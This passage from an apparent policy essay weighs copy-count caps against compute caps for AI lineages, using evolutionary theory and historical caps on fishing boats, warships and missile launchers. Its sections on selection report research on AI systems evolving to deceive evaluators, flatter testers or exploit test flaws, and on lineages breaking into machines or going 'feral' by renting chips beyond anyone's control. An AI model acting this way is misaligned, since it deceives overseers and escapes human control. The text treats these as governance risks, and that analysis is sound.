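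According to the audit, communication can help if agents hold different information, if something outside the team can check their work, or if they make different mistakes. But holding different information doesn't guarantee that communication will help. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the clues to a puzzle among five agents, they found the answer 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. One copy that saw all the clues found it 92.5% of the time.

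Outside checking has produced better results. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes programs along with computer-checkable proofs that they are correct. Its team of agents splits each proof into smaller goals. With GPT-5, until a team had made about 1,200 calls to the model, giving it more compute worked better than starting a second team. For an agent working alone, that point came at about 22 calls. So a lineage can make good use of many cooperating copies if the work divides cleanly and each part can be checked.

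### Fewer copies or slower ones

Using more compute on each task also affects how quickly a new model can spread. After training a model, a developer can run copies of it on the same chips. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that these chips are enough to run millions of copies.

Using more inference per task reduces that number, though Ord adds that one could equally well call this a loss of speed. Suppose the chips can run a million copies at 50 times human speed, doing 50 million days of human work each day. If every task then needs 100 times as much inference, the total falls to 500,000 days of work. The developer can describe this as 10,000 copies working at 50 times human speed or as a million working at half human speed. Both do the same amount of work, and a compute cap would treat them alike, but a count cap of 10,000 would allow the first and forbid the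 second.

Cost may limit the number of copies before either cap does. Each tenfold increase in inference can make a system up to ten times as expensive to use, and Ord thinks the first AI systems to match human workers could cost more than those workers. If so, an operator would have little commercial reason to run many copies until inference became cheaper.

### From benchmarks to lineages that spread

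None of these experiments measured how well a lineage spreads. For a lineage that tried to spread, V would be something like the compute it gains in a month by winning customers, persuading developers to build on it or breaking into machines. Nobody has measured a or b for any of these methods, and the values probably differ between them. Serving customers consists of many separate jobs, so a may be close to 1. Finding a flaw in a well-defended system may take one very capable model, but many small copies could then exploit it.

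Failed attempts also have few consequences on a benchmark. The formula for repeated attempts assumes that the hundredth try is as likely to succeed as the first. But a failed break-in alerts the defenders, and a customer who gets a bad answer may not come back. Repeated attempts are therefore less useful and a high chance of success on the first try matters more, which favours larger models. However, a lineage with copies in many places is harder to shut down, and benchmark scores don't measure that advantage.

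The experiments also cover only a small part of the range that matters. Kim and colleagues tested teams of at most nine agents, while OpenAI has reportedly run about 10,000 on one problem. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks leave out long-term dependencies and feedback from the real world, which would both be central to a lineage that used this month's earnings to pay for next month's compute. The comparisons of model size at equal inference cost stop at 32 billion parameters, so they don't give a value of b for going from 100 billion to 10 trillion.

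## Whether growth without copying still drives selection

If evolutionary success means having more copies, selection between lineages stops once they have all reached a count cap. But operators can still enlarge existing copies, and a lineage that grows this way uses more of the world's chips. Whether this makes it fitter depends on the definition of fitness, which biologists have debated for decades, partly because many plants spread without clearly reproducing.

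### Aspens, dandelions and bacteria

An aspen grove can look like thousands of trees even though every trunk grows from one root system. The botanist John Harper called each trunk a *ramet* and the whole genetic individual a *genet*. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, lists Harper among several biologists who hold that only genets count as individuals in evolution. On this view, an aspen that sends up another trunk has grown rather than reproduced, just as an oak does when it puts out a branch.

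The ecologist Daniel Janzen took the idea further in 1977. Dandelions can make seeds without sex, so the seedlings are clones of their parent. Janzen treated all the plants descended from one fertilised seed as a single "evolutionary individual", in effect a very large tree with no trunk. He said the same of aphids, which reproduce without sex for many generations.

By this reasoning, a lineage of 1,000 identical AI copies is a single individual, like the dandelion, and so is a lineage with one enormous model, like the oak. A cap on the number of copies would then limit how many pieces an individual may be divided into, but not how large it may grow.

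Godfrey-Smith rejects the view that offspring must differ genetically from their parents, mainly because bacteria evolve. On that view, a bacterium that divided without mutating would only have grown, so most of what biologists call bacterial reproduction wouldn't count as reproduction. Human identical twins would be two separate parts of one person. So an exact copy can be an offspring, and 1,000 copies of a model can be 1,000 individuals. But Godfrey-Smith also thinks there is no sharp line between growth and reproduction.

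*Was Dan Janzen (1977) right about aphid clones being a "super-organism"* points out another weakness in Janzen's view, which assumes that members of a clone are identical across the whole genome. *Rapid changes in clonal lines* (2003) suggests that if biologists examined enough of the genome, they might find that every member differs. Copies of an AI model can be identical, so until someone fine-tunes one, Janzen's view fits them better than it fits dandelions.

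### Fitness as persistence or as energy

Godfrey-Smith defines natural selection by differences in how much or how quickly individuals reproduce. By that standard, a lineage that grows without copying itself has not become fitter. Growth counts for more under two other definitions.

The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard, in *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages* (2008), proposes to assess fitness by how well lineages persist. In one of his main examples, an aspen grove can survive for thousands of years by growing ever larger, and its shared roots help it take over ground before competitors do. Growth counts toward fitness on this view because it helps the grove last. But if two AI lineages both last ten years, persistence alone does not distinguish the one that grew a thousandfold from the one that stayed the same size.

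Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, raises a different problem, which is that individuals that never reproduce eventually die out, probably before they accumulate many improvements. Persistence can therefore explain which existing types remain, but it doesn't easily explain how new adaptations arise. To solve this, Papale replaces the requirement for reproduction with one for *regeneration*, some process that keeps renewing the population.

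In *Energy and Evolution* (1976), the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed measuring fitness by control of energy instead of by counting individuals. More exactly, he measures it by *expansive energy*, the part available for growth and reproduction. He imagines two grass seedlings that each spread until they fill a field. The shoots stay connected in one field but lose their connections in the other. A geneticist who counts individuals would call the second grass much fitter, though the biological difference is trivial. Van Valen also points out that a group of animals could evolve much larger bodies and drive all its competitors extinct, yet end up with fewer individuals than it had at the start.

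This is the biological version of the growth loophole. A model can do nothing without compute, so compute plays a similar role for AI systems to the one energy plays for Van Valen's animals. Harris defines fitness as the computing resource that humans allocate to a program's descendants, which is close to Van Valen's definition. Neither definition requires the resource to be spread over more copies.

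Van Valen's view is not the consensus. *Energetics and evolutionary fitness* (Vermeij, Grosberg and Roopnarine, 2025) describes continuing disagreement about how energy relates to adaptation. One rival approach, the equal fitness paradigm, also measures fitness in energy but counts only the energy in surviving offspring, so an animal that grew without reproducing would gain no fitness.

### The same growth counted twice

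An equation by the population geneticist George Price makes the disagreement exact. Its selection term gives the change that selection causes in the average value of a trait:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄

Here z is the value of the trait, w is the factor by which each bearer multiplies in one period, and a bar marks an average. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if bearers with a high z tend to multiply faster, and zero if z and w are unrelated. So a trait becomes more common to the extent that its bearers outgrow the rest.

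Suppose lineages A and B each run 100 copies, and every copy initially uses one unit of compute. In each period, A's operator doubles the compute of every A copy, while B's operator changes nothing. Let z be 1 for A and 0 for B, so the average of z is A's share of the population.

If the population consists of copies, w is 1 for both lineages because neither adds copies. The covariance is zero, and A's share is still one half after three periods.

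If the population consists of units of compute, w is 2 for A and 1 for B. When A's share is p, the covariance is p × (1 − p) × (2 − 1), which gives:

| Period | A's share at the start | Cov(w, z) | Average growth w̄ | Change in share | A's share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/2 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 2/9 | 5/3 | 2/15 | 4/5 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 4/25 | 9/5 | 4/45 | 8/9 |

Lineage A now has 800 units of compute and lineage B has 100. Both calculations are correct, because the Price equation only describes change, and it can do so in any unit, even a useless one such as the disk space each lineage occupies. So we can't use the equation to decide whether A has become fitter. For that we need an argument about what causes later growth.

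The argument for counting compute is that it can bring in more compute. A larger model may win customers or earn money that pays for more chips, whereas an extra copy that nobody uses earns nothing. But compute is the wrong unit for a society worried about how much of what people read comes from one lineage. If A's operator spends the extra compute on larger models running at the same speed, A's copies still write only half of all the tokens, even though A controls far more hardware. If the operator spends it on speed instead, they write eight-ninths.

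The covariance also doesn't show why A grew. Perhaps its owner was richer. A's traits spread through the world's compute either way, but we would expect similar traits to succeed elsewhere only if A's traits helped cause its growth.

### What equal caps prevent

If each lineage instead has a *binding* compute cap of 100 units, meaning that it already uses all 100, A's operator can double the compute of each copy only by shutting down half the copies. Total compute then stays at 100 for each lineage, w is 1 for both, and A's share remains one half. A cap of 100 copies would have allowed the full shift in A's share to 8/9.

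The caps have to be equal and binding. With caps of 400 units, A could grow for two periods and reach a share of 4/5 before its cap stopped it. If a regulator gave A a cap of 800 and B a cap of 100, A would reach 8/9 as before. Tradable caps can fail even if they start equal, because if A bought half of B's allowance, it would hold three-quarters of the total.

A single cap on the two lineages together would not help either. With a joint limit of 200 units, A could still reach a share of 8/9 by taking chips from B, leaving B with about 22 units. Van Valen, in *Evolution as a Zero-Sum Game for Energy* (1980), describes natural ecosystems similarly. The energy available to the organisms in a forest is roughly constant, so one species can gain energy only if others lose it, which makes competition more intense.

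Harris's model extends the comparison over many generations. Its main quantity is the *lineage exponent*, the long-run geometric mean of the average growth factor of a program's descendants in each generation. A lineage that alternates between quadrupling and staying the same size has an exponent of 2, so a lineage that grows by a factor of 2.5 every generation eventually overtakes it. In the example, as long as A keeps doubling, its exponent is 2 and B's is 1, and Harris proves that A's share must then approach 100%. Equal binding caps hold both exponents at 1, so neither lineage can take over.

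Even so, two AI lineages with the same compute quota can divide it differently. Van Valen divides the energy an organism controls into several parts, including waste, maintenance and the expansive energy that he equates with fitness. Similarly, with a quota of 100 units, one lineage might need 90 to serve its existing customers, while a more efficient one needs 50 and has 50 left for designing successors or finding new customers. The cap stops the second lineage from turning this surplus into more inference compute, but it doesn't stop the operator from training a better model, founding a separate lineage with its own quota or lobbying for a higher cap.

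### Selection inside a lineage

The example so far has treated each lineage as a unit, but a lineage may also contain variants that compete with one another, as a tree does. Godfrey-Smith notes that branches of an old oak may have grown separately for hundreds of years, accumulating different mutations, and that each can produce its own pollen and seeds. Most variation among AI copies comes from deliberate changes, so selection can occur among ten differently fine-tuned models but not among 1,000 exact copies.

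The full Price equation has a second term, the average change in the trait from parents to their offspring, weighted toward parents that multiply more. When the units are whole lineages, this term includes everything that happens inside them, and equal caps do not reduce it.

Suppose both operators are at the cap. In every cycle, each makes ten variants of its model, keeps the one that scores highest at holding users' attention, and gives it the whole quota. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten will average about 3 points above the mean. If successors fully inherit each gain, both lineages will have gained about 9 points after three cycles, without any selection between them.

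Running fewer, larger models slows this process, but less than proportionally. The best of 1,000 variants would on average be 6.5 points above the mean, so going from 1,000 variants to ten cuts the gain per cycle by about half. An operator could also test variants one after another. With room for ten large models, it could reserve one place for hour-long tests and get through 1,000 variants in 42 days. The cost of making the variants probably matters more. Fine-tuning a thousand versions of a large model may be affordable, but nobody is likely to train a thousand from scratch.

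Adaptation can continue even if only one model exists at a time. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, illustrates this with a single lock that never reproduces. It has 23 letter wheels and is set to a phrase from *Hamlet*. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to hit the phrase by chance. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, even the slowest version of the search takes about ten minutes.

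Arthur gives three conditions for this kind of selection:

1. The features of a thing vary randomly over time.
2. Some states last longer than others.
3. Variation is not so fast that it destroys earlier gains.

He argues that the aspen grove meets them, and that a neural network does too during training, because the algorithm makes small, partly random changes to the weights and settles where the errors are low. He accepts that biologists may want to reserve the word "evolution" for populations that reproduce. A developer can apply the same process to a deployed model by keeping every change that raises revenue and undoing the rest.

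Papale's objection to persistence therefore has little force here, because AI developers provide the regeneration he requires. An operator who replaces a model with a larger successor every three months will go through 40 generations in a decade, perhaps without running more than one copy at a time. If each successor starts from its predecessor's weights or learns from its outputs, this is descent with modification. A count cap allows it because the number of copies never rises. A compute cap limits the successors' size but not how often they are replaced.

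Arthur's third condition may slow such a lineage when the jumps are large, because a successor with a new architecture, trained from scratch on new data, may keep few of its predecessor's traits. In Harris's model, mean fitness need not rise, but it converges on the highest level that programs can reach if that level is finite and every program has some minimum chance of producing a *locked* copy, one that can only copy itself. Locked copies keep old gains in the population while other programs produce new variants. A lineage that uses its whole quota on one model has no room to run locked copies, though the operator can store the old weights and go back to them if the successor disappoints.

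### Breeding or natural selection

So far, all this selection involves people choosing which models to keep. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that this strongly affects what evolves. They are responding to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that AI systems will tend to become selfish and seek dominance, because AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions and natural selection usually produces selfish creatures.

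Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions. Dogs vary, inherit their temperament and differ in how many puppies they have, yet many breeds have become gentle because breeders wanted gentle dogs. In their view, selfishness tends to evolve when selection is blind, and an animal is domesticated when people control its reproduction. By that test AI systems are domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself in the wild.

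They place growth without copying even further from standard natural selection. Following Godfrey-Smith, they treat Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree, and they class as marginal the cases in which some individuals outgrow others without clearly reproducing, such as empires and human societies. A lineage that expands one model would be similar. This lowers the chance that growth alone would produce animal-like instincts, but empires have still displaced one another.

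They think competition between companies does not make selection blind. Airlines and nuclear power became safer under competition because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses than a reactor and engineers understand it less well. They also say that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, since an army could breed AI systems for lethality, just as people have bred dogs to fight.

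The main disagreement is about what happens when the breeders make mistakes. Boudry and Friederich consider whether a selfish AI would hide its motives to get through selection, and answer that this would not explain how selfishness evolved, because such an AI must already be selfish. Harris's result that selection can favour deception alongside usefulness avoids this difficulty because it assumes no motives. For example, a chatbot that flatters its testers can be deceptive in this sense without having any motives. Selection with locked copies drives both deception and usefulness to their maximum if programs can reach both maxima at once.

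Harris suggests allocating compute by objective tests instead of human judgment. This would remove the pressure to deceive evaluators, but programs might still evolve to exploit flaws in the tests. This conclusion is provisional because the model leaves out communication between AI systems, strategic behaviour and the merging of code from different lineages. Boudry and Friederich stress merging because it mixes lines of descent and so weakens natural selection.

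The domestication argument makes the evolutionary case for a cap less urgent while people control which models run. But Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems copying themselves and competing without supervision could be gravely dangerous. They call this "going feral" and define it by who controls reproduction. A system could fall outside that definition by growing instead of copying itself. If it earned its own money and rented ever more chips for a single copy, no one would be deciding how much compute it got, and it would compete for hardware much as a feral population does. A compute cap would limit such a system if someone could enforce it, but a count cap would not, because the system has only one copy.

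### Hanson's case for more selection

The economist Robin Hanson objects to limits on reproduction for the opposite reason, arguing on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the world needs stronger selection. He writes that today's dominant culture has too little variety and faces too little competition, so it drifts towards habits that make it worse at sustaining itself. His chief example is falling birth rates. He expects world population to shrink within decades and innovation to pause for a long time. Unless something changes first, he expects fast-growing groups such as the Amish to replace the present culture in a few centuries.

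The remedy for cultural drift that Hanson considers most likely is a competitive economy of digital minds. If people could create such minds whenever it was profitable, their numbers would rise quickly, and better-adapted cultures would displace worse ones. He thinks those who want strict limits on reproduction are committed to cultural drift whatever the consequences, and are too confident that governments can manage it. He also says that keeping digital minds subservient is like slavery.

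Equal binding compute caps would block much of what Hanson wants. A lineage with a better culture could not outgrow one with a worse culture, and the cap would protect a failing lineage from its rivals. But selection within each lineage would continue, because a lineage could still try new ways of working and drop those that failed. A count cap would preserve more of Hanson's remedy, since successful lineages could still outgrow the rest by enlarging their models.

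Hanson's argument also depends on adaptive cultures being good ones, but a culture can be adaptive, meaning able to grow and last, without being worth having. One commenter on the post asks why a highly competitive digital culture would leave weaker humans with resources it could use. Another imagines an AI devoted to housekeeping whose descendants fill the future with spotless, empty houses. Hanson finds it inexplicable that people expect digital minds to exterminate humanity soon, but he offers no evidence about what such minds would be selected for.

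In practice, restraint may also not last. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that a single lineage reproducing exponentially would restart competition everywhere, because even beings with no interest in reproducing would have to compete with it for resources. He expects futures without such competition to be unstable, though he thinks the competition might reward cooperation as well as conflict. His argument starts from an AI that copies itself, but a lineage that doubled the size of a single model every year would put the same pressure on everyone else's supply of chips.

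## What happened when boats, warships and missiles were capped

The growth loophole existed long before AI. During the twentieth century, governments limited the number of salmon boats in British Columbia, the size of cruisers and the number of nuclear missile launchers. In each case, boat owners or governments expanded something the limit didn't cover. A few related limits worked better, mostly because they applied to a total or to the catch.

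### Salmon boats

Canada first limited salmon boats in 1889, with 500 licences for the Fraser River. It gave 350 of them to canneries in proportion to their canning capacity. Canneries expanded to get more licences and investors built new canneries, so the government abandoned the limit in 1892.

A longer-lasting limit began in 1969 and covered the whole coast of British Columbia. *Troubling the License* (2020), an article from NiCHE, a network of environmental historians, reports that the government issued 5,870 Class A licences to boats that had landed at least 10,000 pounds of pink or chum salmon in 1967 or 1968. Boats with smaller catches got Class B licences, which ended when the boat was retired. Owners could replace Class A boats, at first with boats of any size.

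Within two years, owners had replaced 76 boats with 76 others that could carry more than three times as much in total, 596 tons instead of 186. The value of the boats had risen tenfold, from $174,000 to $1.77 million.

The government responded with one rule after another:

1. From 1970, a new boat could have no more tonnage than the one it replaced. But naval architects could enlarge the hold without raising the official tonnage.
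2. A further rule said that the new boat could be no longer than the old one.
3. Owners had been combining the tonnage of several small boats to license one large one, often a seiner, which encircles whole schools of fish with a net. The government banned this practice, known as pyramiding.
4. In 1977 it stopped licensing additional seiners, though some owners found ways around the ban.

Owners kept investing in engines, electronics and powered gear, which no rule covered. By 1981 the fleet had shrunk from more than 6,100 boats to 4,739, partly because the government had bought and retired several hundred. Yet its fishing capacity had doubled or perhaps tripled. Limiting everything that added to that capacity would have been almost impossible to enforce and would also have blocked useful improvements.

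The licence limit was only one cause of this growth. Salmon prices rose steeply in the 1970s, and the federal government gave Pacific fishers $133 million in aid between 1974 and 1981, which helped pay for bigger boats. Without any limit, the fleet might have grown even more. Canada kept the licences. In 1996, under a reform called the Mifflin Plan, it bought back more of them and tied the rest to particular areas and types of gear, according to the Alaska Commercial Fisheries Entry Commission.

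### Limiting the catch instead

British Columbia's halibut fishery shows what happens when a regulator limits the catch itself. From 1979 it had 435 licensed boats and an annual limit on the catch of the whole fleet. The season closed when the fleet reached that limit, so

catch = boats × catch per boat per day × days in the season

The rules limited the number of boats and the total catch but did little to limit what a boat could catch in a day. Yearly figures in Munro's *The Effect of Introducing Individual Harvest Quotas Upon Fleet Capacity* put the daily catch at about 260 pounds per boat in 1980, when 333 boats fished for 65 days, and about 3,280 pounds per boat in 1990, when 435 boats fished for six days. That is nearly 13 times as much. Sporer's *Initial Allocation of Transferable Fishing Quotas in Canada's Pacific Marine Fisheries* credits the increase to advances such as automatic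 baiting machines, but notes that halibut had also become more abundant.

Munro explains why owners kept investing when the fleet could already catch all the fish it was allowed. Suppose the right to catch the annual limit is worth $100 million in future operating profits, 100 boats are enough to catch it, and a boat costs $250,000. With 100 boats, the expected share per boat is $1 million, so adding another is profitable. This remains true until there are 400 boats and the expected share has fallen to $250,000, the price of a boat. The extra 300 boats catch no additional fish, and they cost $75 million that the fishery would have kept as profit with only 100.

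In 1991 Canada gave each licensed boat its own share of the annual catch. An owner could no longer gain a larger share by fishing faster, and the race ended at once:

| Year | Rule | Active boats | Season, days | Catch, million pounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Limited licences, shared catch limit | 333 | 65 | 5.7 |
| 1990 | Same | 435 | 6 | 8.6 |
| 1991 | Individual quotas, almost no trading | 433 | 214 | 7.2 |
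| 1993 | Individual quotas, with leasing | 351 | 245 | 10.6 |
| 1998 | Same | 288 | 245 | 12.9 |

The fleet began to shrink only when owners could lease quota to one another. Sablefish quotas, by comparison, allowed unlimited leasing from the start, in 1990, and the number of active boats fell from 47 to 30 that year.

Individual quotas also made the overall limit easier to enforce. Sporer reports that the halibut fleet exceeded its shared limit in every season from 1979 to 1990 except 1980. From 1991 to 1999 it did so only once, by 0.9%. But enforcement was expensive. Boats could land halibut only at designated ports, where independent monitors counted and weighed the fish. Management had cost about 50,000 Canadian dollars a year before the quotas. Afterward, the direct costs rose to about a million, which the fishers paid.

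Quotas do not suit every fishery. Salmon runs vary so much from year to year that Canada could not easily have promised each boat a fixed catch in advance, which is one reason it kept trying to limit the boats instead.

### Battleships and cruisers

The Washington Treaty of 6 February 1922 was an attempt to stop a naval arms race between the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It limited battleships and battlecruisers, together called *capital ships*, more fully than it limited cruisers. The text in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924) gives these limits for the United States and Britain:

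| Type of ship | Largest ship, tons | All ships of the type, tons |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 35,000 | 525,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 27,000, with two of up to 33,000 | 135,000 |
| Cruisers and other warships | 10,000 | No limit |

The limit on total tonnage worked much as a compute cap would, because a navy that wanted larger ships had to accept fewer of them. For example, the treaty let Britain build two new capital ships of up to 35,000 tons each, but once they were finished it had to scrap four older ones totalling 91,500 tons, leaving it with 20 capital ships instead of 22.

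Cruisers had a limit on size but not on number. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history, the negotiators gave up on limiting the number or total tonnage of smaller warships because the dispute over them became so heated. They based the limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns on an existing British class. Navies soon adopted this maximum as the standard design, because a smaller cruiser would have been at a disadvantage against one built to the limit. By 1930 Britain and Australia had built or were building 15 cruisers with 8-inch guns, and Japan 12.

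Britain, which had a large empire to patrol, suffered most from this. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, it wanted 70 cruisers but could not afford that many of the new type. At 10,000 tons each, they would have totaled 700,000 tons, more than its whole allowance for capital ships. Britain therefore pressed for a smaller maximum cruiser size at conferences in 1927 and 1930.

The London Treaty of 1930 closed the gap by limiting the total tonnage of cruisers for Britain, Japan and the United States. It also limited the number of cruisers with guns larger than 6.1 inches. The United States could have 18 of these, totalling 180,000 tons, Britain 15 totalling 146,800, and Japan 12 totalling 108,400. Cruisers with smaller guns had a tonnage limit but no limit on number.

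Navies then made ships in the lighter class as powerful as they could. Japan designed the Mogami class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, and the United States replied with the Brooklyn class, which had fifteen 6-inch guns. After the treaties lapsed, Japan replaced the Mogamis' guns with 8-inch ones.

Even a limit on tonnage depends on what counts as weight. The treaty text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* excludes fuel, lubricating oil, fresh water and ballast water from a submarine's tonnage. A navy could therefore load a submarine with fuel for a longer voyage without using more of its tonnage allowance. Similarly, an AI model's inactive weights don't count toward a FLOP cap.

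### Missiles and warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I Interim Agreement on 26 May 1972. For five years, it froze the number of launchers for long-range ballistic missiles, which are silos on land or tubes in submarines. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* lists 1,054 American launchers on land and 656 at sea, the same numbers as in 1967. Either country could add launchers at sea, up to an agreed level, if it dismantled an equal number of older ones. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes the agreement as a holding action meant to allow time for further talks.

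The freeze did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The United States was already fitting its missiles with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which let one missile deliver several warheads to different targets. The *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), an American defence of the agreement, projected that this would raise the Minuteman force from about 1,100 warheads to 2,100 without any new launchers. The agreement also allowed both countries to modernise their missiles, but it barred them from converting light-missile launchers into heavy-missile launchers, according to the text in a National Academies volume.

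The American MIRV programme began before the agreement, so the freeze did not cause it. The United States reportedly had no plans for more land-based launchers anyway. For the United States, the main achievement was stopping the Soviet Union from building more. But the reference article *SALT Treaties* concludes that the growth in warheads seriously undercut the value of both SALT agreements.

SALT II, signed on 18 June 1979, was meant to close the gap by limiting MIRVs as well. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* traces its framework to a 1974 meeting in Vladivostok, where the two leaders agreed to limit each country to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers and 1,320 systems with MIRVs. The final treaty also capped warheads per missile, at 10 on a new type of land-based missile and 14 on one launched from a submarine. These limits were still high. Each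 country could have 820 land-based missiles with MIRVs, which could carry 8,200 warheads at 10 per missile.

An inspector cannot see from outside how many warheads a missile carries, so SALT II counted launchers by type. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* reproduces the definition, under which every launcher of a type developed and tested for missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) counted towards the limit, whatever it held. An AI regulator could similarly count each chip at its peak speed instead of measuring the computation it performed.

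The US Senate never approved SALT II, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says both countries kept to its terms until 1986. The START I treaty of 1991 was the first to limit the total number of warheads.

### What carries over to AI

These cases support the concern that growth will continue in whatever a cap leaves unlimited. The evidence that the cap itself redirects growth is strongest for cruisers, which navies designed to match the limit, and weakest for MIRVs. A cap on the number of AI copies resembles the salmon licences and the launcher freeze, since all three limit the number of units but not their size. The opposite rule, which would limit the size of each model but not the number of copies, carries the risk seen with cruisers.

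The halibut quotas worked better than the boat licences partly because they limited the catch, which was what threatened the stock. The equivalent of the catch for AI is less clear. If the aim is to limit a lineage's power, compute is closer to fishing effort, because better software gets more out of each operation, just as better gear got more out of each day at sea. If the aim is to slow selection, and fitness is measured in compute, as in Harris's model, then compute is equivalent to the catch. In elections the equivalent is votes, which a society can limit directly.

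Software also improves much faster than fishing gear. A halibut boat's daily catch took ten years to rise nearly 13-fold. At the 3.22-fold annual gain estimated for AI algorithms, the same improvement would take a little over two years. At that rate, a fixed compute cap would allow more than 10,000 times as much work after eight years, which is how long the naval powers took to close the cruiser gap. The rate may not last that long, but an AI regulator would still have much less time to correct a mistake.

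Copies of a model are also much harder to count than ships. The Washington Treaty let a navy start building a replacement capital ship three years before the old one was due to retire, and its rivals could watch the work in the shipyard. An operator can copy a model in minutes, and an outsider would see nothing. Large data centres are easier to observe than copies, which favours limiting compute over limiting copies.

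A regulator should be wary of copying the halibut scheme's trading of shares. Trading reduced waste by letting some owners fish other owners' shares, but if AI lineages traded their caps, equal caps could become unequal again. From 1999, Canada limited concentration in the halibut fishery by generally allowing a boat to hold no more than 1% of the total quota.

Munro could not establish what happened to the halibut boats that stopped fishing. Some may have stayed in port, while others may have moved to fisheries without individual quotas and worsened the overcapacity there. Chips are far easier to reassign than boats, and an operator who reaches a cap on inference can use spare chips to train the next model.

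## Limits that combine number, size and total compute

A regulator can close the growth loophole in a count cap by also limiting each copy's compute. If a lineage may run at most K copies, and each copy may use at most m FLOP per second, the lineage can never use more than K × m FLOP per second. With K = 1,000 and m = 10¹³, the limit is 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, the same as the compute cap in the earlier example. To enforce this limit, the regulator only has to check copies one at a time.

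The limit on each copy has to cover speed as well as size. If a rule only caps models at 100 billion active parameters, an operator can still run every copy ten times faster, as far as the hardware allows, and use ten times as much compute. A limit in FLOP per second covers both, but it lets an operator trade one for the other. A model with 10 trillion active parameters stays within a limit of 10¹³ FLOP per second if it writes one token every two seconds. A 10,000-token task would then take five and a half hours. Few customers would accept that, but someone who wanted one very good answer might. A society that objected to very large minds as such would need a separate limit on parameters.

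### Three designs

Another design keeps the compute cap and also limits the share that any one copy may use. A regulator could also apply all three limits at once. The compute cap B then matters only if it is less than K × m, because otherwise the other two limits already keep total compute within it.

| Design | Example | What it bounds | What stays free | Useful work it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
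| Count cap with a size limit | K = 1,000, m = 10¹³ | Number, compute per copy and total compute | How well each copy uses its compute | 10,000 translators with 1 billion parameters each, which would use a tenth of 10¹⁶ |
| Compute cap with a share limit | B = 10¹⁶, at most 1% per copy | Total compute and compute per copy | Number of copies | One 10-trillion-parameter model working on a proof at 50 tokens per second, which would use a tenth of B |
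| All three | K = 10,000, m = 10¹⁴, B = 10¹⁶ | Number, compute per copy and total compute | How well each copy uses its compute | The large model, and also 100,000 of the translators, which would fit within B |

The count cap with a size limit wastes the most compute, because an operator with many tiny jobs or one huge job must leave most of its allowance unused. The share limit mainly affects people with a single hard problem. How much they lose depends on how well a hundred smaller copies can replace one large one, which varies widely between tasks.

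A share limit could instead apply to each variant of a model, counting all its copies together. The operator in the earlier example makes ten variants in every cycle and gives the whole quota to the best, for an average gain of about 3 points. If no variant may use more than a quarter of the quota, the operator has to run at least four to use all of it, and the best four average only about 1.8 points above the mean. But the operator can still derive all ten of the next variants from the best one, so the models in use would lag slightly behind the best but improve just as fast from one cycle to the next. To slow selection inside the lineage, the rule would have to restrict which models become parents.

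### Aguirre's limits on training and running

Aguirre's 2025 essay proposes initial hard limits of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total computation behind any AI output, including training, and 10²⁰ FLOP per second on the rate at which a system runs. Companies would have to report models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, a rate that roughly 1,000 H100 chips can reach. The United States would first ask companies to stop any training runs above the hard limit, then negotiate an agreement with China and other countries. An international agency could later lower the limits as algorithms improved.

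The limit on the running rate restricts size and speed together, but at 10²⁰ FLOP per second it is too high to restrict the size of a single copy. At 50 tokens per second, it would allow a model with 10¹⁸ active parameters. The limit on total computation, 10²⁷ FLOP, is much tighter. At 20 tokens of training text per parameter, it allows training a model with about 2.9 trillion parameters. The 10-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would need 12 times as much computation. An operator could stay within the limit by training it on less text, but the model would be less capable than its size allows. The rate limit would then allow about 350,000 copies of the 2.9-trillion-parameter model to work together at 50 tokens per second.

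How much this limits replication depends on what counts as one system. For any output, Aguirre counts every computation that could have changed it. Copies that exchange messages therefore share one limit, while copies that never affect one another each have their own. The difference is large for a chatbot. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) estimates that OpenAI answers 2.5 billion prompts a day, and that the average prompt takes 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP on a model with half a trillion parameters. That averages 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, nearly a quarter of Aguirre's limit if all the chats count as one system. If unrelated chats count separately, each is far below the limit, which then doesn't restrict how many there are. Aguirre designed the limits to prevent superintelligence, for which the power of a single system matters more than the number of systems.

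His accounting does cover some cases that are awkward for other rules. A distilled model's total includes the computation used to train its teacher, and computation spent on self-play games counts towards any model that learns from them. However, the total leaves out trial models that developers train and then reject. An operator could train a thousand variants, keep one and count only the computation behind that one, so the rule would not curb selection within a lineage.

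### Lowering the limits as efficiency improves

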